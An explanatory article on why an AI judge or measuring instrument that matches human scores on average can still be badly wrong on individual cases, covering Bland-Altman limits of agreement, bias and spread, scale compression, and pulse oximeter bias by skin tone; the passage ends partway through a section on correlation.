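# When good average calibration conceals unreliable individual model judgments

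## What does it mean for a model's judgments to be right on average?

An AI judge is a model that scores or labels a piece of work, usually text written by a person or another model. Most judges today are large language models, which are trained on text and can follow written instructions. The judge receives a marking guide and the work itself, such as an essay, a chatbot's answer or a summary of a patient's record, and returns a number, a category or a probability. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 medical studies that used them to score single answers, choose between two answers, check facts against a reference or attach safety labels. People use AI judges mostly because expert marking is slow and expensive.

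Before relying on a model as a judge, people usually compare its scores with those of human experts on a sample of work and report how well they match overall. The overall match can be very good even when many of the model's individual scores are badly wrong. How much this matters depends on whether people will use the scores one at a time or only in bulk.

Each exam mark is used individually. In spring 2026, Texas schools filed 64,489 requests to rescore written answers in the state's reading exams, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which relays figures from The Texas Tribune. Human markers raised more than 13,300 of the scores. A computer had first graded 58% of those, and people the other 42%. State officials distinguish the Texas engine from generative AI, but with either one, accuracy across the whole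 state doesn't help a child whose own answer got the wrong mark. A company that uses a model to flag dangerous conversations also acts on one conversation at a time. A developer who trains a model on a judge's verdicts uses them individually too, because each reward applies to one response. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes this use alongside benchmarks.

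A benchmark score or failure rate is different, because it is only the share of a model's answers that the judge accepted or rejected. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) use a language model to estimate what fraction of each day's views on Pinterest went to content that broke the rules. They don't need to know whether the model was right about any given picture to estimate that fraction.

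A judge that is good enough for the second use may be poor for the first. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) took majority votes from panels of 5 to 17 AI judges on five benchmarks. The votes were wrong on 19% to 37% of the items, depending on the benchmark.

### Eight essays with no bias

A case is one thing that the judge scores. People compare the judge's score with a reference score, which usually comes from one or more human experts and contains errors of its own. The difference is the judge's score minus the reference score on one case. The bias is the mean of the differences over all cases, and the spread is their standard deviation, which measures how far single cases stray from the bias. Medical statisticians use the same two quantities to compare instruments, as the University of York's *Assessing Agreement Between Methods Of Clinical Measurement* explains.

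Suppose a teacher and a judge both mark eight essays out of ten.

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Judge's score | 5 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Difference | +3 | +1 | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 | −3 | −1 | 0 |

Both means are 5.5, so the bias is zero, but the judge did not match the teacher on any essay. Ignoring signs, the differences average 1.75 points, and two of the eight essays are off by three points. To calculate the spread of the differences, we divide the sum of their squares, 30, by seven (one less than the number of essays) and take the square root, which gives 2.07 points. The limits of agreement are the bias plus and minus 1.96 times the spread. They give a range for single differences, here about four points in either direction.

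The teacher gave the seventh essay 8, but the judge gave it 5, the same mark it gave the worst essay in the pile. The three extra points that another student received offset this error in the average, but they don't help the student who wrote the seventh essay.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

People often call a judge like this one well calibrated, but the term is confusing because it has two meanings. Applied to scores, it means that the judge has no bias, so its marks match human marks on average. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, uses it roughly this way when he advises users to calibrate a judge against essays that people have already marked. Applied to probabilities, it means that predictions match frequencies. If a judge gives each of a hundred answers an 80% chance of being acceptable, about eighty of them should be acceptable. Rao and Callison-Burch call a judge's bias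 in scores its "offset" and use "calibrated" only for probabilities.

Other sources use "calibration" more loosely. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) calls a model well calibrated when its average absolute error is low, a test the eight-essay judge would fail. The University of York notes that calibration in clinical measurement means checking an instrument against known true values, which essays don't have.

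The eight-essay judge passes in the sense of scores. The sense of probabilities does not apply to it, because it gives none. Both senses describe groups of cases, though, and a judge can satisfy either without getting any particular case right. (Calibration curves, which plot how often events happen against the predicted probability, are also summaries of groups.)

### How the error divides

The total error splits neatly into a part that the bias measures and a part that it misses. Write d for the difference on one case and b for the bias. Every difference is the bias plus a remainder:

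d = b + (d − b)

Squaring both sides gives

d² = b² + 2b(d − b) + (d − b)²

Now average over all the cases. The remainders average to zero, because b is the mean of d, so the middle term vanishes:

mean squared error = b² + mean of (d − b)² = bias² + variance

The variance is the square of the spread, except that it divides by the number of cases instead of one less. For the eight essays, the mean squared error is 30/8, or 3.75, all of which is variance.

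Real judges have some of each. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had three models mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities on the usual 0 to 100 scale, where ten marks separate most degree classes. They report each model's bias and its root mean squared error (the square root of the mean squared error, expressed in marks). The table below shows the figures for 106 Cambridge assignments. The last two columns follow from the formula.

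| Model | Bias | Root mean squared error | Share of squared error from bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −1.1 | 7.5 | 2% | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | 7.3 | 13% | 6.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −4.2 | 8.2 | 26% | 7.0 |

Someone choosing the judge with the smallest bias would pick Gemini, which has the widest spread of the three. The least biased model also had the widest spread at Manchester Metropolitan University, though not at Nottingham. The gaps in spread at Cambridge are under a mark, too small to rank the models. But a small bias clearly didn't come with a small spread, and even for Claude, the most biased model, variance made up about three quarters of the squared error.

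### What a bigger sample and a correction can do

A larger validation study measures the bias more precisely but does not reduce the spread. The uncertainty of an estimated bias, its standard error, is the spread divided by the square root of the number of cases. With eight essays that is 2.07/√8, or 0.73 points, so the zero in the table is weak evidence that the judge has no bias in general. With the same spread, the standard error would be 0.07 for 800 essays and 0.007 for 80,000.

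The error on the next essay stays at around two points, however large the sample. Averages become more accurate as the sample grows because scores that are too high offset scores that are too low, but the error on a single essay has nothing to offset it. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the spread of the errors without making that spread smaller.

This is why bias can often be found with a small sample. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) gives the smallest sample needed to distinguish a judge's bias from zero. Very small samples were often enough to detect that models mark grammar and conventions too harshly, while detecting bias on traits such as the quality of ideas typically took many more essays. For the judge in the example, the standard error formula implies that detecting a bias of half a point would take about 66 essays.

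Bias is also easy to remove. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Its bias is two degrees and its spread is zero, so subtracting two makes every reading correct. An AI judge's spread is rarely zero. Suppose the eight-essay judge had given every essay one point more. Subtracting the bias of one point would restore the scores in the table above, including their errors. In general, subtracting the same number from every difference shifts their mean but doesn't change their spread.

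Sunkavalli tried this correction on twelve judges and 977 Brazilian practice essays, which carry marks from 0 to 1000. He estimated each judge's bias on a set of human-marked essays, subtracted it, and measured the error on other essays. Without correction, the root mean squared error averaged 191 points. Using ten marked essays reduced it to 167, thirty to 162 and a hundred to 160, so most of the improvement came from the first ten. The remaining error came from disagreement about particular essays.

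He also looked at how the correction affected passing and failing, using a pass mark of 600 and one of the harshest judges, Amazon's Nova Lite. Before the correction, 56% of all essays passed with the human markers but failed with the judge, and 1% did the reverse. Afterwards the figures were 10% and 16%. Because these disagreements partly cancelled out, the judge's overall pass rate was only six points too high, even though it disagreed with the human markers on 26% of the essays. Some of these disagreements may be the human markers' mistakes, since the corpus has only one set of marks per essay.

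### When wrong passes make up for wrong failures

The way errors cancel is easiest to see when the judge only says yes or no. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers are acceptable, and the judge passes 85% of the acceptable answers and 10% of the rest. It passes 340 acceptable answers and 60 unacceptable ones, for a total of 400, so its estimate that 40% of the answers are acceptable is exactly right. But it has also failed 60 acceptable answers, so 12% of its verdicts are wrong, and 15% of the answers it passed should have failed.

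The match depends on the mix of answers. Dobi and colleagues give the general formula. If θ is the true rate, r the share of true cases that the judge catches and f the share of the others that it wrongly counts, then

reported rate − true rate = f − (1 − r + f)θ

With r at 85% and f at 10%, the right-hand side is zero only when θ is 40%. If 70% of the answers in a batch are acceptable, the same judge's estimate will be 62.5%, and if 10% are acceptable, it will be 17.5%. These errors appear even though r and f have not changed. A team that validated the judge on last year's model, when 40% of the answers were acceptable, would find no bias and would then understate the progress of a better model.

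*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a more lenient judge, which passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. By the formula, that judge reports the correct rate when the true rate is 75%, but reports 45% when the true rate is 25%. Both papers correct for this by estimating r and f on cases that people have labelled, then calculating the true rate as the reported rate minus f, divided by r − f. This corrects the average but doesn't change any individual verdict.

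An exact match of this kind has occurred in real data. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) used Zephyr, a small, older open model, to find hate speech in 500 tweets. Human labels and Zephyr's labels both put the share of hateful tweets at 43.0%. But Zephyr missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones. That is about 68 mistakes in each direction, so more than a quarter of the tweets were labeled wrong. Kotte calls the match accidental, and the results from three other wordings of the prompt support this, with estimates of 40.4%, 36.6% and 47.0%.

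### Scores pulled toward the middle

A judge's errors often follow a pattern instead of falling at random. In the table of eight essays, the judge overrated the four weakest by one point on average and underrated the four strongest by one point. Statisticians call this pull toward the middle of the scale compression, or central tendency.

A judge can be right on average but wrong on individual essays without any randomness. Suppose the teacher's mean score is 5.5, and the judge's scores fall half as far from that mean as the teacher's do. An essay the teacher scores 2 then gets 3.75, and one the teacher scores 9 gets 7.25. The judge predictably scores weak essays too high and strong essays too low, each by half the distance between the teacher's score and the mean, and these differences average zero over the whole class.

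Corsi and colleagues found this pattern in all three models at all three universities. On average, the models gave 11.6 marks too many to assignments that people had marked below 50, and 11.9 too few to First-class work (70 and above). They gave only 1.7 too few to work that people had marked at 60 to 64. It would be hard to infer errors as large as those at the extremes from the overall bias, which was between −0.8 and −4.2 depending on model and university. When the human marks for two assignments differed by ten, the models' marks typically differed by 2.5 to 3. Explicitly instructing the models to resist the pull toward the middle improved none of them.

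Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in medicine. They asked GPT-5 to score 597 clock drawings, a quick test for cognitive impairment, on a scale from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5. It came within one point of the human score 92% of the time. But it gave a 1 to nearly 60% of the drawings that humans scored 0, and a 5 to only 22% of those that humans scored 5. It gave more 5s to drawings that humans scored 4 than to those they scored 5. Part of this tendency toward the middle comes from the scale itself, since a judge can only miss a 0 by scoring too high. A conventional image model that the team had trained on human-scored clocks erred toward the middle on 25.6% of the drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5, so GPT-5 does have an extra tendency toward the middle, but a smaller one than its scores alone would indicate.

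A second reason to discount such figures is that human marks depend partly on luck. The essays with the lowest marks include some that a marker treated too harshly. Even a perfect judge would score those higher, which looks like compression. The University of York's notes warn against plotting differences against either method's own values for this reason. Sunkavalli avoided this problem by using English essays that two trained people had marked independently. He sorted the essays by the first person's marks and measured the judges against the second person's. Compression remained clear in two of the four essay sets, was absent from one, and reversed in the other.

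Corsi and colleagues had only one mark per assignment and could not run that check, so the errors of nearly 12 marks that they report are probably somewhat inflated. Random error in the human marks is unlikely to explain all of this. The standard deviation of the models' marks was between 0.46 and 0.83 times that of the human marks. If two markers' errors are independent and equally large, a judge that knew each assignment's true merit would have a ratio equal to the square root of the correlation between the markers. Corsi and colleagues cite correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 for comparable marking, so that judge's ratio would be at least 0.69, well above the lowest of the models' ratios.

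Stretching the judge's scores until they vary as much as the human ones can make them less accurate, because it multiplies the random part of each error along with the useful part of the score. For Claude, Corsi and colleagues found that adding a constant to every mark cut the mean absolute error from 7.39 to 6.71, while shifting and stretching together raised it to 7.58. For the eight essays, matching the variation in the teacher's marks raises the average error from 1.75 points to 1.84, while the bias stays at zero.

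## How far off can a single judgment be when the average error is near zero?

Medical researchers faced this question with measuring instruments long before language models existed. In *Assessing agreement between methods of measurement*, Altman and Bland recall that when they began work as medical statisticians in the 1970s, researchers usually compared two ways of measuring something by reporting a correlation coefficient. The coefficient measures how closely two sets of readings follow a straight line, so doubling every reading from one instrument doesn't change it. Altman and Bland wanted to know how far apart two readings on the same patient were likely to be. They proposed limits of agreement, which are calculated from only the bias and the spread of the differences between paired readings.

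### Two peak flow meters

A peak flow meter measures how fast a person can blow air out of the lungs, in litres per minute (l/min). Bland and Altman (1986) compared the large Wright meter with the smaller mini Wright in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*. Seventeen of Bland's colleagues and relatives blew into both meters, and the comparison uses each person's first reading from each meter. Bland chose people with very different peak flows and collected the data only to illustrate their statistical method, so the results are not evidence about the two products.

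The calculation starts by subtracting one reading from the other for each person. Bland and Altman subtract the mini meter's reading from the large meter's. This is the reverse of judge minus reference, so a negative difference means that the new instrument read higher. The seventeen differences have a mean of −2.1 l/min and a standard deviation of 38.8. The limits lie two standard deviations either side of the mean:

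−2.1 − (2 × 38.8) = −79.7 l/min

−2.1 + (2 × 38.8) = 75.5 l/min

If the differences follow a normal distribution (the bell-shaped curve), 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, which Bland and Altman round to 2. The mini meter might therefore read about 80 l/min higher than the large one, or about 76 lower. (The paper's text reverses these two directions.) Bland and Altman called differences this large unacceptable for clinical purposes.

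The bias doesn't show how much the two meters can disagree on a single person. One person blew 178 l/min on the large meter and 259 on the mini, while another blew 423 on the large meter and 350 on the mini. The differences average 29 l/min when their signs are ignored, but almost cancel when signs are included.

The peak flows don't need to follow a normal distribution. Subtracting one reading from the other removes much of the variation between people and leaves mostly measurement error, which is more likely to be normally distributed. A histogram of the differences is enough to check this.

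### Plotting the difference against the mean

A second check is a Bland-Altman plot. Each point represents one person, with the difference between the two readings on the vertical axis and their mean on the horizontal axis. Three horizontal lines mark the bias and the two limits. If the points form a level band of even width, one pair of limits describes the whole range fairly. If the band tilts, the bias changes with the size of the measurement, and if it widens, the spread of the differences changes too.

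The horizontal axis shows the mean of the two readings because the true value is unknown and the mean is the best available estimate of it. An ordinary scatter plot of one meter against the other is much less revealing. The readings on the large meter run from 178 to 656 l/min, and a disagreement of 50 l/min looks small on a graph covering that range.

Altman and Bland saw the plot as a way to support the numbers by checking that the bias and the spread don't depend on the size of the measurement. Many researchers now treat the plot as the method itself.

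### How precise the limits are

Another seventeen people would have given different limits. The uncertainty has two sources, the estimate of the bias and the estimate of the spread. With n cases and a spread of s, the variance of the bias is s²/n, and the variance of twice the spread is roughly 2s²/n. Adding them gives the standard error of each limit:

standard error of a limit ≈ √(3s²/n)

For the peak flow meters, the standard error of each limit of agreement is 16.3 l/min. The 95% confidence interval runs from −114.3 to −45.1 for the lower limit and from 40.9 to 110.1 for the upper limit. These intervals are very wide, but even if the true limits were the most favourable values in them, about −45 and 41, Bland and Altman would still have judged the agreement unacceptable.

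### How far apart is too far

The limits describe how much the two meters' readings may differ, and whether that is acceptable depends on how the readings will be used. Bland and Altman explain that if the meters rarely differed by more than 10 l/min, doctors could swap one for the other, because so small a difference wouldn't change how they treat anyone. A possible difference of 100 l/min would probably make the mini meter unsuitable. Only five of the seventeen pairs of readings were within 10 l/min of each other.

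They advise deciding on the tolerable difference before the study, partly because the sample size should depend on it. Deciding beforehand also helps because a team that has already seen limits of plus and minus 14 marks can easily persuade itself that 15 is tolerable.

Bland and Altman's second example compares a new pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, with an existing saturation monitor. The oximeter read lower by 0.42 percentage points on average, with a confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.70. The limits of agreement ran from 2.0 points above the monitor's reading to 2.8 points below it. Bland and Altman were content for the oximeter to replace the monitor.

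The oximeter had a detectable bias but the mini meter did not, since the confidence interval for the meters' bias ran from −22.0 to 17.8 l/min and included zero. A test of whether the average error differs from zero would therefore have passed the mini meter and failed the oximeter, even though the mini meter's individual readings were less reliable.

### The eight essays again

For the judge in the eight-essay example, the limits of agreement are about plus and minus 4.1 points on a ten-point scale. If the judge gives an essay 5, the teacher might have given it anything from 1 to 9. This estimate is rough because it comes from only eight essays, and the confidence interval for the upper limit runs from 1.1 to 7.1. With a hundred essays and the same spread, the interval would narrow to about 3.3 to 4.8.

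The same arithmetic gives limits of about −15.6 and 13.4 marks out of 100 for Gemini 3 Flash, the least biased of the three models that Corsi and colleagues tested on Cambridge assignments. A grader that is about one mark off on average could plausibly place an assignment a whole degree class too high or too low.

### How widely researchers use the method

The method has become routine in medicine. *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments* (Zaki, Bulgiba and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 210 studies from 2007 to 2009 that compared instruments, and 178 of them (85%) used the method. The search required the word "agreement", which probably favoured papers that report limits of agreement, so the true share may be lower.

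Twenty of the studies used only methods that the reviewers consider inappropriate, such as correlation or a comparison of means. One of these, a 2009 study by Anderst, compared two ways of tracking how bones move, with a sample of 17. None of the biases differed significantly from zero, and the paper concluded that the new technique had "excellent accuracy". As the peak flow data show, a bias near zero can't support that conclusion.

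### When the differences change along the scale

A single pair of limits works only if the judge is equally biased and equally erratic on weak and strong work. Bland and Altman's paper describes a case where this condition fails. Two ultrasound views of the heart gave estimates of how fast the muscle fibres shorten, and these differed more when the speed was high, so constant limits were too wide at low speeds and too narrow at high ones.

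Their remedy is to take logarithms of both measurements first. A difference between logarithms corresponds to a ratio, so the limits become ratios when converted back. For about 95% of hearts, one estimate would be between 0.80 and 1.27 times the other. This method works when errors grow in proportion to the thing measured. It rarely works for marks, because zero has no logarithm and AI judges tend to err in opposite directions at the two ends of the scale.

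For marks, fitting a regression line to the difference plot and drawing the limits around that line usually works better. This allows the bias to be positive for weak essays and negative for strong ones. If the scatter also changes, a second line fitted to the sizes of the residuals (each point's distance from the first line) estimates the spread at each level. For normal errors, the standard deviation is about 1.25 times the average size of the residuals. Both lines need a decent number of cases at every level, but graders of student work typically have few very bad or very good essays.

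Bland and Altman thought it was fairly safe to ignore a complicated pattern in the errors, because the resulting limits would tend to be too far apart and so would not lead anyone to accept a poor instrument. That is reasonable for the sample as a whole, but less reassuring if the judge will mainly mark work from the part of the scale where the errors are largest.

### Whole numbers, floors and ceilings

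Whole-number marks out of ten can't differ by 4.1, and an essay that deserves 9 can't receive 13. The limits can therefore be misleading on a short scale, though rounding does little harm on a long one.

*Hip Reconstruction in Children with Cerebral Palsy* compared treatment plans based on X-rays with plans based on CT scans, each scored 0, 1, 2 or 3. It argues for going beyond kappa, which measures agreement on categories and corrects for chance, because kappa can't show whether the two methods are interchangeable for a given hip. The methods would count as interchangeable only if the estimated range for 95% of the differences lay between −1 and 1.

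Suppose a judge uses the same four-point scale and matches the expert on 90% of cases. It scores 4% of cases one point too high, 4% one point too low, 1% two points too high and 1% two points too low. The average squared difference is 0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × 4, or 0.16, so the spread is 0.4 and the limits are plus and minus 0.78. With a large sample this judge would pass, although one score in ten is wrong by at least a whole category. The limits contain only the exact matches, which are 90% of cases rather than the expected 95%.

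The simplest solution is to count how many cases differ by zero, one, two and three points. Percentile limits do something similar for longer scales. They come from sorting the differences and cutting off the lowest and highest 2.5%, which requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For the four-point judge, they are −1 and 1. They are the better choice when a histogram shows a skewed distribution or a few very large errors, and there are several hundred cases. With only eight essays, there is nothing to cut off, so the limits are just the lowest and highest differences in the sample.

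### Small samples

The usual formula for the limits treats the bias and the spread as exactly known. Francq, Berger and Boachie (2020) point out in *To tolerate or to agree* that limits from a small sample are therefore too narrow on average. They find the usual remedy, a confidence interval around each limit, confusing because it gives the reader four numbers when two would be enough. They prefer tolerance intervals, which include the uncertainty about the bias and the spread in one wider range.

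The table shows how much this matters for the essay judge. A prediction interval should contain the next difference 95% of the time. The tolerance interval in the last row is stricter because, with 95% confidence, it contains at least 95% of all future differences. Both intervals assume normally distributed errors.

| Range for the difference, in points | 8 essays | 100 essays with the same spread |
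|---|---|---|
| Limits of agreement | ±4.1 | ±4.1 |
| Prediction interval | ±5.2 | ±4.1 |
| Tolerance interval | ±7.7 | ±4.6 |

With a hundred cases, the choice between the first two rows hardly matters. With eight essays, the limits of agreement are clearly too narrow, and the tolerance interval covers most of the scale, reflecting how little so small a sample can establish. Tolerance intervals make most sense when the sample is small or when someone must guarantee a maximum error.

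### When the reference has almost no error

Plotting the difference between two scores against their mean works best when both scores contain similar amounts of error. In *The Bland-Altman method should not be used when one of the two...*, Taffé, Zuppinger and colleagues (2022) simulated a nearly perfect reference and a noisy new method that compressed the scale. The new method read 0.75 too high when the true value was 25 and 5.5 too low when it was 50. Yet the fitted line on the difference plot was almost flat, so a reader would have concluded that the new method was about two points too low everywhere.

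The reason is a small piece of algebra. Call the new method's score y₁ and the reference y₂. The slope of the line through the plot depends on how the difference varies together with the mean, and this covariance is

cov(y₁ − y₂, (y₁ + y₂)/2) = [var(y₁) − var(y₂)] / 2

So the line is flat whenever the two sets of scores have the same variance. Compression makes a method's scores vary less, and random error makes them vary more. With the settings Taffé and colleagues chose, the two effects almost exactly cancel, giving variances of about 52.4 and 52.2.

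Their alternative is to regress the difference on the reference alone. In the simulation, this recovered the compression and estimated the slope of the new method's scores at 0.79, when the true slope was 0.75. They also reanalysed a phone app that estimates the calories in a meal from a photograph, using a dietician with a precise scale as the reference. The difference plot suggested almost no bias at any meal size. Regression on the dietician's figures showed that the app overestimated meals under 200 kilocalories and underestimated larger ones.

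For the eight essays, the trend in the judge's error also depends on the choice of horizontal axis. The error falls by 0.21 points for each extra point in the mean of the two marks, falls by 0.5 for each extra point in the teacher's mark, and rises by 0.3 for each extra point in the judge's own mark. If the teacher's marks were perfect, the fall of 0.5 would be the right figure.

But teachers' marks are not perfect, and here the argument turns around. When the reference contains random error, Taffé and colleagues' regression exaggerates the compression. The slope it finds is

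true slope / (1 + error variance of the reference / variance of the true values)

They want the variance of the true values to be at least a hundred times the error variance. If two human markers make independent errors of equal size, that ratio corresponds to a correlation of 0.99 between their marks. Corsi and colleagues cite correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 for university marking, so essay marking falls well short of that requirement.

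The formula can also correct for the problem, because for two such markers the regression slope is the true slope multiplied by their correlation. In Corsi and colleagues' data, when human marks differed by ten, the models' marks differed by 2.5 to 3. Even dividing by 0.47, the lowest of those correlations, gives only 5.3 to 6.4, still well short of ten.

The regression on the reference is therefore the better method when a judge estimates something that a computer can check exactly, such as how many automated tests a piece of software passes. For essays, the usual plot is a safer start, but it requires equal and constant error variances and a constant bias. When those assumptions fail, Taffé and colleagues recommend measuring repeatedly with at least one of the methods. Taffé (2022), in *Use of clinical tolerance limits for assessing agreement*, develops such a technique to estimate the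 probability that two measurements fall within a tolerable difference. It often works well with one measurement from one method and five or more from the other. That could suit AI judges, since running a judge five times costs much less than paying a second teacher. However, a judge that misreads an essay the same way every time will look very precise.

These problems affect the overall limits less than the fitted line. In the simulation, limits for the whole sample would be about −12.5 and 7.7. The range that actually contains 95% of the differences is −8.7 to 10.2 at the bottom of the scale and −15.0 to 4.0 at the top. The limits are therefore off by two to four points at each end of the scale, but they are still wide enough to show that the method is imprecise.

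### The case for regression

The sports scientist Hopkins (2010) would drop limits of agreement altogether. *A Socratic Dialogue on Comparison of Measures* has Socrates and Plato discuss how to measure how much Athenian oarsmen train. The oarsmen's own reports are the practical measure, and records kept by their slaves are the near-perfect criterion. Socrates recommends regressing the criterion on the practical measure. The regression line converts any new report into the best estimate of the true amount of training, and the scatter around the line is the typical error of that estimate.

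The regression is useful for AI judges because someone using a judge has its score and wants to predict what an expert would have said. For the eight essays, the predicted teacher's mark is 5.5 plus 0.7 times the amount by which the judge's mark exceeds 5.5, so a judge's mark of 8 becomes 7.25. But the prediction's typical error is 2.1 points, about the same as the original spread, because the regression corrects a systematic pattern and this judge's errors are mostly scatter.

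Hopkins also thinks that limits of agreement set an impossible standard. He assumes that differences matter once they exceed a fifth of the standard deviation between people. To keep 1.96 times the spread below that, the spread can be only about a tenth of the standard deviation between people, and the correlation with a perfect criterion must then be at least

1/√(1 + 0.1²) = 0.995

The arithmetic is right, but the requirement is strict because Hopkins chose a fifth of a standard deviation as the default tolerance. Bland and Altman let the people who will use the measurement decide how large a difference is tolerable. If those users could tolerate errors of half a standard deviation, the same formula would require a correlation of 0.97, and for a full standard deviation, 0.89.

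His more basic complaint is that knowing two measures are interchangeable is of little use if neither is any good. That is a fair warning for anyone who validates a judge against a single hurried marker. It doesn't favour regression, though, because a regression fitted to poor marks has the same problem.

Replying to an earlier version of Hopkins's argument, Batterham (2004), in *Commentary on Bias in Bland-Altman but not Regression Validity Analyses*, had already sensibly suggested using regression for comparisons with a gold standard and limits of agreement for comparisons between two imperfect methods. By that rule, most studies of essay graders call for limits of agreement, because they compare two imperfect methods. The two camps also disagree less about single cases than their tone suggests. Hopkins calls a correlation of 0.75 acceptable for some research on populations, but says that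 anyone who used such a measure on its own to rank or select individuals would make many mistakes.

### Limits that hide a group

All the methods so far pool the cases, which can hide a group that the judge treats much worse than the rest. Suppose a judge marks 1,000 essays, 100 of them by students writing in a second language. It marks those 100 four points too low on average and the other 900 about 0.44 points too high, with a standard deviation of 2 points in each group. The overall bias is zero, and the limits for the whole sample are plus and minus 4.7 points. About 5.5% of all the essays fall outside those limits, which looks unremarkable, but 36% of the second-language students' essays do.

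Pulse oximeters have had a problem of this kind with skin colour. Their readings can be checked against the oxygen saturation of arterial blood, which a laboratory machine measures directly. Concern grew in 2020, when doctors at the University of Michigan Hospital compared the two. When the oximeter read 92% to 96%, which looks fairly safe, the arterial value was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients.

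Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues (2022), in *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, analysed 30,039 pairs of readings from US veterans' hospitals. The limits follow from the bias and spread they report for white and Black patients. The last row combines the two groups, weighted by number of pairs.

| Patients | Pairs | Bias | Spread | Limits of agreement |
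|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 21,918 | 2.3 | 6.6 | −10.6 to 15.2 |
| Black | 6,498 | 4.0 | 7.3 | −10.3 to 18.3 |
| Both | 28,416 | 2.7 | 6.8 | −10.6 to 16.0 |

The combined limits are close to those for white patients, who supplied most of the data. If the differences are roughly normal, about 5% of the readings from Black patients are too high by more than the combined upper limit, compared with 2% of those from white patients. All these ranges are far wider than Bland and Altman's −2.0 to 2.8, partly because the readings come from routine records and could be up to ten minutes apart.

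*A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* lists results that Burnett and colleagues obtained during surgery. The average error was close to zero for both white patients (−0.2 points) and Black patients (0.6 points), but individual errors varied more for Black patients, with a standard deviation of 9.1 points compared with 6.3 for white patients. The 95% limits of agreement were therefore about −12.5 to 12.1 points for white patients and −17.2 to 18.4 for Black patients.

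The differences in bias between skin tones are small when pooled across studies. *Impact of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximetry Blood Oxygenation*, a meta-analysis, reports an average bias of 0.70 points for light skin and 1.27 for dark skin. Differences of this size can still matter a lot when people act on a threshold. Suppose an oximeter's readings have a spread of 2 points in everyone, but are on average 0.75 too low on light skin and 0.75 too high on dark skin. The root mean squared error is 2.1 points in both groups. Suppose also that patients should seek help if the oximeter reads 94% or less. Among patients whose true saturation is 92%, about 8% of those with light skin and 27% of those with dark skin will get a falsely reassuring reading.

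*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in five fingertip oximeters that England's health service had supplied to covid patients at home. The study used 11,018 pairs of readings from 903 people in intensive care and measured skin tone with an instrument. At the same arterial saturation, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 points higher on average on dark skin than on light skin. When the arterial value was 92% or lower, 1.2% to 26.9% of readings on light skin were above 94%, compared with 7.6% to 62.2% on dark skin, depending on the device. False alarms, however, were less common on dark skin.

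The root mean squared error showed no consistent pattern across skin tones, because random scatter accounted for most of it. Yet this is the only accuracy figure that the current international standard for oximeters requires, and it can come from just ten people, with no requirement about their skin tone. The consequences extend beyond covid. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes research from the hospital group Mass General Brigham in which oximeter-based scoring detected about 20% fewer of the breathing events visible in airflow in Black participants than in white ones.

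The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a more demanding test in its draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). Manufacturers would test at least 150 people, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups, and collect at least 3,000 pairs of readings. The root mean squared error would have to stay below 3 points. The bias could differ between groups by at most 1.5 points at saturations above 85%, and 3.5 points at lower ones. The FDA also asks for difference plots with 95% limits and a separate colour or symbol for each skin-tone group. It wants the differences plotted against both the mean and the arterial value alone, the two disputed choices for the horizontal axis.

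Martin and colleagues doubt that this is strict enough. A gap of 1.5 points is at the upper end of what they measured, and gaps of that size were associated with large differences in missed cases. They suggest tighter criteria may be needed where people use a fixed threshold to decide whether to seek care. The guidance is still a draft, and Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is a second-tier priority for the agency's 2027 fiscal year.

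## Why is a high correlation weak evidence that two graders agree?

Studies of AI judges often report a correlation with human scores, whereas a medical study would give limits of agreement. A correlation (r) of 1 means that two sets of scores, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Across 13 healthcare studies that Li and colleagues compared, the correlation between judges and experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. For the eight essays, the correlation between the teacher's marks and the judge's is 0.59, and it would still be 0.59 if the judge had given every essay two points more.

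### Bland and Altman's five arguments

Two sets of readings can be perfectly correlated without agreeing. They agree only if every point on a graph of one against the other lies on the line of equality, where both readings are the same, but the correlation is 1 if the points lie on any rising straight line. This is the most basic of five reasons Bland and Altman gave in 1986 for not using correlation to test agreement.

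Changing the scale of one measurement also doesn't change the correlation, but it makes the measurements disagree. Skinfold calipers pinch a fold of skin, so they measure two thicknesses of fat. Their readings correlate perfectly with the same readings divided by two, but nobody could use the two sets of figures interchangeably.

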